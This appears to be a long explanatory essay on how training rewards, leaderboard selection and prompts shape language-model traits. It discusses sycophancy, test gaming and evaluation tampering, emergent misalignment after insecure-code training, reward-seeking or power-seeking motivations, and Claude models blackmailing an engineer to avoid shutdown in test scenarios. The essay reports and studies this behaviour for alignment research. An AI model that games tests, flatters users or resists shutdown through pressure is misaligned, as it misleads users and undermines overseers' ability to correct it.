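During training, the thumbs ratings selected for responses that pleased users. Developers then used thumbs ratings again in the A/B test of the finished model, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well in both training and the test, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward.

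The equation that Soubki and colleagues use for responses, ΔT = Cov(ω, s), also describes a developer's choice of which of N candidate models to launch. Here s is how often each candidate shows the trait, and ω is N for the launched candidate and zero for the rest. The covariance then equals the launched model's value of s minus the candidates' average. Suppose three candidates flatter users in 10%, 20% and 45% of responses. Their average is 25%, so launching the third results in 20 percentage points more flattery than a random choice would on average. This choice changes no parameters, so the developer can only select among traits that training has already produced.

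But people making a launch decision can use information that no grader had. OpenAI describes its expert testers as experienced model designers who have internalised the Model Spec. The Model Spec therefore had a second way to affect what users received, because these testers could recommend against a launch. In this case, OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its reviews.

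### Selection by public vote

Developers can also choose between models using votes from the public. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes that score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta offered for download.

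LMArena responded within days (quoted in Willison, 2025). It described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 35th when Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive about it in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for such rankings had misled Meta, because it didn't produce the best feedback or the most use in Meta's own products.

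Voters liked a cheerful tone, among other things. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of responses on the site. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for tone, emojis, length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell and Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Length had a much larger coefficient than tone in their regression, so cheerfulness was only part of the advantage. They also warn that their analysis is observational, and cheerful responses may be better in other ways.

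In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. They argue that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains an unfair advantage.

Some of that advantage is luck. Every score contains random error, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where many of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Estimates of how much luck adds in practice differ. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that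 the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also points out that the two copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

How much of a score is luck hardly matters for a model's traits, though, because luck doesn't change how the model behaves, and new votes remove it from the score. A real difference in cheerfulness remains, and if voters like cheerfulness, new votes will confirm that the more cheerful variant is ahead. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best models is good and that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements, but "improvement" here means winning more votes, which a change of tone can do. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard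 Policy*, last updated in September 2025, developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously. Scores from these tests stay preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which corrects for luck but not for selection of whatever voters prefer.

Maverick is limited as evidence about released models because Meta tuned one version for voters and released another. The tuning was also deliberate, unlike the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they could not establish whether Meta chose its entry by comparing them. The case does show that a developer can quickly make a model more popular with voters, and that the more popular version may not be the one the developer thinks is best for its users.

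### How sycophantic are released models in 2026?

Researchers use the word for several kinds of behaviour and test them separately, so there is no single figure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests.

SycEval asks a model a question and then rebuts its answer. The score is how often the model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Changes from incorrect to correct are counted separately, so a model isn't marked down for accepting a valid correction.

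In another test, from Perez and colleagues, users state opinions about philosophy, politics or language technology, and the score is how often the model expresses the same opinion. If a question has two answers and users are evenly divided, a model that ignores their opinions will still match them half the time, so a score of 50% does not by itself show that the model is adapting to users.

ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of users' desired self-image. The GPT-4o update's tendency to validate doubts and anger seems closest to this kind. A model could do that without ever abandoning a correct answer, so a good SycEval result would have given OpenAI little reassurance. Researchers have since divided the subject further, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for example, evaluates only excessive praise.

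The most direct evidence that the problem persists comes from a study of advice about personal relationships by Cheng and colleagues. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that AI systems validate users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. Some validation is ordinary politeness, so a raw percentage can't show how much is too much without a human comparison. The study was published in March 2026, so it doesn't cover this year's newest models.

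A finished model's high sycophancy score also doesn't show that its graders rewarded sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examine models at successive stages of training, which can separate the sycophancy that preferences add from what was there before.

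Sycophancy may also come with a trait the developer wants. A *Nature* paper from April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), is titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. OpenAI similarly said of GPT-4o that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. If warmth and sycophancy tend to occur together, a developer who declares warmth and rewards it faithfully may get both.

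### The goblins

In the second OpenAI case, models increasingly used the words "goblin" and "gremlin", a trait that nobody had declared wanted or unwanted. In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, the company investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of the two words asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

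The words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

A playful prompt could account for some of this, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It compared responses written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered about the thumbs ratings, because it comes from the grader's scores and not from the finished model's behaviour. Because the responses were to the same task, the difference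 also can't be explained by some tasks producing both more goblins and higher scores.

It's less clear whether the reward favoured the words themselves. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the response, but it reports no such test. The words would have spread either way, because an unscored trait spreads when it accompanies a high-scoring one.

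OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy responses, they would also have roughly tripled in other responses, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.3%. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This could happen because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

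The habit could then also spread through the model's own writing, because OpenAI reuses some responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A habit in those examples can continue without any grader rewarding it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

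OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the reused examples from that of the rewards, so it's unclear from GPT-5.5 how long the habit would have lasted through imitation alone.

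OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction OpenAI added in response, which tells the model not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI even published a command for starting Codex without the instruction. Developers can find an unwanted trait before launch and still release the model with it, which is easy to defend when the trait is this harmless.

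The case supports the strong claim in one respect, because a trait that no one had asked for raised the score and the model acquired it. But the Nerdy reward favoured goblins only in responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so a model that mentioned goblins only to Nerdy users would have earned the same scores from that reward as one that mentioned them to everybody. Something other than the score must have determined how widely the habit spread.

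## Can the same rewards produce different traits?

The Nerdy reward didn't determine how widely the goblin habit would spread, and the reward in every training run leaves a similar gap. The average score, J, depends only on how the policy responds to the training prompts, so two policies that respond identically to those prompts earn the same score, even if they behave very differently elsewhere. Most situations in which a trait could appear never come up in training, so the scores alone can't determine which traits a model acquires.

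The strong claim could still hold if models nearly always extended the rewarded behaviour to new situations in the same predictable way. Researchers can test whether they do by keeping the scores, or even the responses, the same while changing some other part of training.

### Does a model learn to seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that a model trained on scores learns to seek high scores. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He doesn't expect policy-gradient methods such as PPO to produce such agents in general.

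In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press makes the AI more likely to repeat what it just did in similar situations, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose the AI later learns that the button causes these updates and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make future presses more likely. But no earlier update has strengthened a tendency to choose actions because they lead to the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the AI to press it. Reward could become the AI's goal if the AI was already choosing actions to get reward and training strengthened that tendency.

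In November 2022, Turner corrected his essay's claim that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward. This isn't true in general, because the parameter changes that make a response more likely may not strengthen the computation that produced it. He revised the claim to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He added that evolution didn't produce creatures that seek what it selected for. This is consistent with his objection to forecasting AI from evolution, because he uses evolution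 here only as a counterexample.

Turner said he wasn't certain of this account, and he expected intelligent agents to place some weaker value on reward. He also hadn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining data includes much text about tests, grades and incentives, so it may produce reasoning about its score from the start, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that reasoning.

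Turner's main conclusion is compatible with the strong claim, because an AI that collects trash because it was rewarded for doing so has acquired a rewarded trait, whether or not it seeks reward. The example of the red object is a bigger problem for the strong claim, since it shows that several traits can earn exactly the same reward.

### Different motivations with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay, asks which traits selection would favour. It treats a model's decisions as the combined result of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. The essay defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. It uses the term to predict behaviour, without implying that the network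 contains a distinct component for each motivation.

The essay describes three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible score for a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for output that a reward model rates highly.

| Motivation | Why it scores well in training | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or something closely tied to it | It favours whatever the grader rewards | Probably continues to follow local incentives |
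| Seeking a long-term goal | High scores preserve the motivation until there is a chance to pursue the goal | Probably seeks power, which is useful for almost any such goal |
| A mixture of learned habits, such as passing visible tests and flattering the reward model | Together, the habits cover everything the grader rewards | Depends on the habits, and may resemble behaviour in training |

Developers couldn't tell from watching an agent in training whether it seeks reward or seeks to keep its influence over the model's behaviour, but they could offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking agent would accept, even if developers then tried to remove the tendency to do so. An agent that sought to keep its influence would refuse, because accepting could lead developers to train that influence away.

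The essay also explains how a flawed reward can select against the motivation developers intended. If some tests contain errors, an agent motivated only to do what its developers intended gives up the points that the faulty tests offer, so it scores lower than all three kinds in the table. But the flawed reward doesn't determine which of the others replaces the intended motivation. That depends partly on which patterns the network forms most easily, and very little is known about this.

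The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits a model learns. A model with a general motivation, such as seeking reward, already scores well on an unfamiliar kind of task, while a model with a mixture of habits has to learn a new one. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough. EleutherAI's Qwen models seem closer to a mixture of habits, since they learned particular exploits without much of a general strategy.

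Commenters on the essay objected that the first dangerously capable AI systems are unlikely to score close to the highest possible reward, so we may learn little about them from what earns the maximum. One also thought the essay leaves out reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about its own goals, which could matter a great deal in more capable systems.

### Users who were always right

Sycophancy can result from training in which agreeing is always correct. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems. In every training prompt the user proposed a correct solution, and in every response the assistant praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem.

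The researchers then tested the model with users who were wrong, and found that the training had made it sycophantic. Confirming only correct solutions and confirming every solution fit the training examples equally well, and the model became too inclined to confirm solutions whether or not they were correct. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, although Wichers and colleagues don't use that term and their model learned by imitating examples rather than from rewards. Rewarding accuracy on the same examples would have left the same ambiguity.

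A developer can reduce the ambiguity by including prompts in which the user is wrong, but the correction may be slow. Suppose an accurate answer earns one point, users are wrong in 5% of the prompts, and the model is equally likely at first to agree with everyone or only with users who are right. Always agreeing earns 0.95 points on average, and agreeing only when the user is right earns 1. If each tendency applies to every prompt and nothing else changes, then under the replicator equation the odds favoring the accurate tendency grow by a factor of exp(0.05t) after t units of training. The probability of that tendency reaches 99% after about 92 units. With half the users wrong, it would take about nine.

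### Learning to game from honest solutions

In 2025, researchers tested whether a model could learn to game its tests from training examples that contained only honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems whose prompts included some test cases, one of them incorrect. A program could pass every test only by making a special exception for the incorrect case. In a system prompt, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. The model gamed the tests on 28% of the problems.

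The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem, favoured honest ones, and removed any remaining gamed solutions, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on these examples, one with the encouraging system prompt still in place and one without it, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the prompt gamed less than the original model, as expected after training on honest solutions, but the copy trained without it gamed significantly more than the original. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions to train other OpenAI models without the encouraging prompt. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already gamed often before training. Still, every model gamed more than it did after training with the prompt.

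The reasoning before the code probably explains this result. Half the reasoning traces contained a reference to a test case, 32% a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% an observation that a test was wrong. The model is following an instruction when it reasons this way under the encouraging prompt, but without that prompt it learns to reason about passing tests unasked, which can later lead to a gamed solution. For models that already gamed the tests often, training on so many honest solutions may have mattered more.

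Some readers doubted that the filter had removed every gamed solution, because another language model had done most of the judging. One of the researchers replied that the dataset was small enough to check many examples by hand. She had also searched for suspicious words, and had removed two or three gamed solutions the judge had missed. The team had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge to tell honest answers from gamed ones.

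Another reader suggested that filtering had left mainly problems that were hard to game, where a response could do little more than talk about gaming. The researchers answered that they had sampled ten responses per problem, so they could often find an honest solution even where gaming was common. This makes the reader's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A third objection concerned the comparison used to show the size of the effect. The researchers reported that training on honest solutions without the encouraging prompt produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on gamed solutions. But the "ordinary" training kept that prompt, which may have taught the model to game only when instructed. The objection is good and makes the comparison much less impressive, though it doesn't affect the finding that gaming rose above its original level in two models.

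Turner had suggested that training might go wrong even with perfect labels, and he took the result as support for his view of reward. A critic replied by distinguishing two claims. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model write similar reasoning more often. The second is that training strengthens whatever internal computation produced a response. The experiment supports the first claim much more directly than the second. The researchers agreed that repeating the training on the code without the reasoning would be informative.

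The experiment used supervised training on filtered samples, which is a rough substitute for reinforcement learning. Keeping honest responses and discarding the rest resembles giving a reward of one for honesty and zero for gaming. But a reinforcement learning run would keep sampling new responses. Gamed ones would score below average and become less likely, which might reverse the effect. The researchers said this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game today. Their result still counts against the strong claim, because gaming increased even though the filter rejected every gamed solution it detected.

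### Changing only the prompts

The honest solutions taught gaming after the researchers replaced the prompt that had produced them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the same idea in the opposite direction. A model writes responses to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, and the researchers then train it as if those responses had answered prompts that permit misbehaviour. If x is the discouraging prompt and x′ the permissive one, the policy gradient becomes

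E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x′)]

where y is a response to x. The score stays the same, but the update changes how the model responds to x′. Because the responses behave better than x′ requires, the model learns to resist misbehaviour even when the instructions permit it.

The researchers tried this on four tasks whose flawed training signals rewarded sycophancy, code with special exceptions for incorrect tests, code that overwrote the evaluation function, and responses that met the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality. They report that recontextualisation prevented models from learning any of the four behaviours while preserving their ability to give useful answers.

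Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged, and removes the request before testing. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits, even for prompts on other subjects. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect, so the researchers could choose which habit the model learned without changing the responses.

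Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model generally. The gradient shows how this could work. If each response has its own adjustable number, the slope of log π(y | x) with respect to that number is 1 − π(y | x). A response that starts with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, while one that an instruction has already made 90% likely gets only 0.1. Real networks share parameters between responses, so this is only a rough guide. But it fits a finding about insecure code, where an instruction that described the unwanted behaviour worked and a very similar one without the description didn't.

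Wichers and colleagues tested the method on more practical problems. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding an instruction to write such programs reduced gaming in later tests. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers think the gamed examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

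Inoculation also reduced sycophancy on the divisor problems, but small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In general, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the starting model didn't follow the instructions at all, so choosing an instruction by its effect before training failed.

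The three methods pair responses with training prompts in different ways.

| Method | How the responses were produced | Prompt used in training | Result when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions, encouragement removed | Under a prompt that encourages gaming | Neutral | More gaming than if the original prompt had stayed |
| Recontextualisation | Under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |
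| Inoculation prompting | From existing examples, or under the training prompt itself | Requests the unwanted behaviour | Less of that behaviour without the request |

None of these methods needs a better grader, but developers need some idea of what the grader gets wrong. Wichers and colleagues point out that nobody can write an inoculation prompt for a behaviour they haven't anticipated. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

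### What insecure code taught

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. About 20% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

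Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. These models showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. The training responses were identical, so the difference must have come from the requests.

One possible explanation, proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of character, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond to the prompt in that way. Writing insecure code in reply to an ordinary request suggests that the assistant is careless or malicious, but writing it when the user asked for insecure code suggests only that the assistant follows instructions.

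One can express this with Bayes' rule. Let P(c) be the probability that the assistant is a character of kind c, and let π_c(y | x) be the probability that such a character gives response y to prompt x. After an example, the probability becomes

P(c | x, y) = P(c) π_c(y | x) / Σ P(k) π_k(y | x)

where the sum runs over every kind of character, k. As an invented example, suppose a competent and well-meaning character writes insecure code in reply to 1% of ordinary requests, a careless one 30% of the time and a malicious one 60%. If the user asks for insecure code, all three comply 90% of the time.

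| Kind of character | Before training | After one insecure reply to an ordinary request | After two | After any number of insecure replies to users who asked for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 95% | 34.5% | 1.3% | 95% |
| Careless | 4% | 43.6% | 49.3% | 4% |
| Malicious | 1% | 21.8% | 49.3% | 1% |

Real training changes a network much more gradually. But the calculation shows how training on the same code could produce very different traits, and why the insecure code alone might not be enough to distinguish carelessness from malice.

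The persona explanation also accounts for some stranger results. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. They also cite evidence from inside language models that the patterns of activity representing sycophancy or sarcasm in human characters influence the assistant as well. Researchers can make the assistant sycophantic or sarcastic by adding those patterns to the model's activity.

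It is easier to explain results with the persona account than to predict them. Tan and colleagues found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some emergent misalignment. Most people would probably have predicted a harmless eccentric, though one could imagine an unpleasant character with such tastes. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced the misalignment, as it did with training on insecure code and on gaming. Tan and colleagues think the model may treat the odd tastes as signs of ill intent, which the instruction then accounts for. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the persona account describes AI assistants.

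If the account is broadly right, it considerably weakens the strong claim. A grader could give insecure code the same score in both settings, but whether the resulting model is broadly harmful could depend on what users had asked for. An example's implications about the assistant come from pretraining, where the model learned which kinds of behaviour usually occur together.

### Does the behaviour disappear or depend on the prompt?

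Critics of inoculation prompting argue that it may leave the unwanted behaviour in the model and only make it depend on the added instruction. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, two Qwen models gamed nearly 100% of the time with the instruction used in training and almost never without it. A developer would want this result if the instruction never appears again, but it shows that the models could still game readily.

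Similar prompts can bring the behaviour back too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, each following an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when tested with that formatting. The researchers then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In seven of ten runs, this reduced the rate to 1% or less in tests without the added sentence, but restoring the sentence raised it to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some runs. Results varied widely between runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better.

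*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can have this effect. It finds that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce internal activity more like the inoculation prompt's. Similarity in internal activity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does.

Some of inoculation's apparent benefit may also come from changing the prompt between training and testing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes some of the effect to the model linking its new behaviour to whatever fixed prompt it was trained with. In their experiments, even irrelevant sentences in the training prompt sometimes weakened a trait when the test prompts lacked them. Wanted traits could weaken in the same way. Using thousands of rewordings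 of the inoculation prompt often restored the wanted traits, but it usually brought back more of the unwanted behaviour too.

The effect seems to depend on what the prompt describes, as well as on whether a prompt is present. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, and these were much less effective at preventing gaming than instructions that requested gaming.

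This problem also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of the answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for answers in a coding format. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the mixture was nearly harmless.

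Whether such behaviour counts as a trait depends on how common its triggers are. Misbehaviour in most coding tasks is much closer to a trait than the narrow fault of misbehaving only after one peculiar sentence. Unlike behaviour tied to a narrow trigger, the goblins spread well beyond the Nerdy prompt, possibly because it asked for playfulness and never mentioned goblins. If Tan and colleagues are right that a prompt keeps a trait from spreading only when it describes that trait, the Nerdy prompt wouldn't have stopped the goblins from spreading. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on OpenAI's models.

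### How much the reward leaves open

Most of these experiments used imitation, so the most relevant evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained models in real reinforcement learning environments and found that learning to game the tasks also led to emergent misalignment. Telling the models during training that gaming was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%. Gaming earned the same reward in both cases, but what else the models learned from it depended heavily on how it was described in the prompt.

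Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's experiments than in their own. Anthropic's models were trained on their own responses, with their reasoning included, and gaming may be less closely associated with malice than insecure code is. Their tests give some support to the first two reasons. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it other questions with the inoculation prompt restored. Its answers were misaligned 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own responses, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data was associated with a fall in misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

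*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But the method seems less reliable for preventing gaming itself. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculation during reinforcement learning suppressed gaming only partially and inconsistently, with average rates between 23% and 45% across the reported conditions.

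If developers scored a model in enough different situations, any remaining difference between traits would eventually affect its score, so a defender of the strong claim could reply that more training would close these gaps. In the divisor example, even a few mistaken users would start to separate accuracy from agreement. But the scores would have to cover the situations that matter, and developers can't foresee all of them. MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave their misaligned models further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations. The misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled those conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents.

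Reward therefore constrains behaviour most tightly on prompts like those in training, if the model tries the rewarded behaviour often enough to learn it. Beyond those prompts, the same scores are compatible with quite different traits. This does not affect the weak claim, because the prompts, examples and starting model that influence the outcome are all part of training. The strong claim requires knowing not only what the graders rewarded, but also what the training prompts asked for and which kinds of behaviour the starting model already associated with one another.

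## Does declaring the desired traits make a difference?

The same scores can produce quite different traits, so a developer's declaration might partly determine which traits a model develops. It might also have no effect, if the company publishes the declaration and trains its models as before.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are two of the best-known declarations. Guo and Wolfe explain that the Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and default behaviour in matters such as honesty, personality and style. OpenAI keeps revising it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should respond to false or unsupported premises. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

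A developer can give such a document to graders as instructions, train the model on it, include it in prompts, or test finished models against it before release. Prompts can change what a model learns from the same responses, as inoculation prompting does. A release standard helps only if somebody checks the model against it before launch, and OpenAI did not do this for sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. A declaration could have the most lasting effect on a model's traits when graders use it or the model is trained on it.

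### Written principles in place of raters

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues summarise its two stages in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer according to written principles, and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. In the second, an AI judge uses the principles to choose between answers, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The principles therefore affect both the answers used for fine-tuning and the rewards. A 2023 follow-up study found that even one short principle, "do what's best for humanity", partly addressed problems that researchers would otherwise have had to list one by one.

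Anthropic now also uses its constitution to write training examples, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They wanted to stop the Claude 4 models from taking seriously harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, where the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nobody had declared this trait, and the researchers don't think any reward encouraged it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat conversations, and they believe that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction. The behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even without the new methods, which is one piece of evidence for this explanation. If they are right, neither the declared traits nor the reward scores would have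 predicted this one.

To correct the model's behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when they generated the examples with an added instruction about ethics and transparency, then removed the instruction before training. The most efficient examples were conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice.

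To produce this advice, Claude drafts a user's request based on one section of the constitution and improves the draft. It then answers the request under a system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution. Finally, it rereads the conversation alongside that section and rewrites the answer to follow the section as closely as possible.

| Training examples | Harmful actions in the test scenarios |
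|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens, or pieces of text) | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers written under the added instruction (about 30 million) | About 3% |
| More of these (about 85 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, rewritten with the constitution in view (3 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

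The assistant behaved well in every example in the second row, so correct actions alone can't explain the later gains. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gains to the reasons in the answers. The better examples explain why one action is preferable to another, and a model can apply a reason in situations very different from the example.

The large effect in the last row may not be due to the constitution, because the final step adds the constitution and a second draft at the same time. A version in which Claude rewrote its answers without the constitution would show which one mattered, but the researchers don't report one. Either way, the model learned by imitation here, with no grader scoring its responses, so the result counts against the strong claim.

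The study also shows that a developer can overestimate how well its training worked if it tests a model on situations similar to those in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on dilemmas that resembled the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer training.

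### Training a model to reason from a specification

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model to reason through a written safety specification before it answers. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant rules, and the model writes out how the rules apply before it responds. A judge with access to the same rules discards poor examples. The developer then fine-tunes a model on the rest but leaves the rules out of the prompts, so the model has to learn what they contain. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge again uses the specification to score answers.

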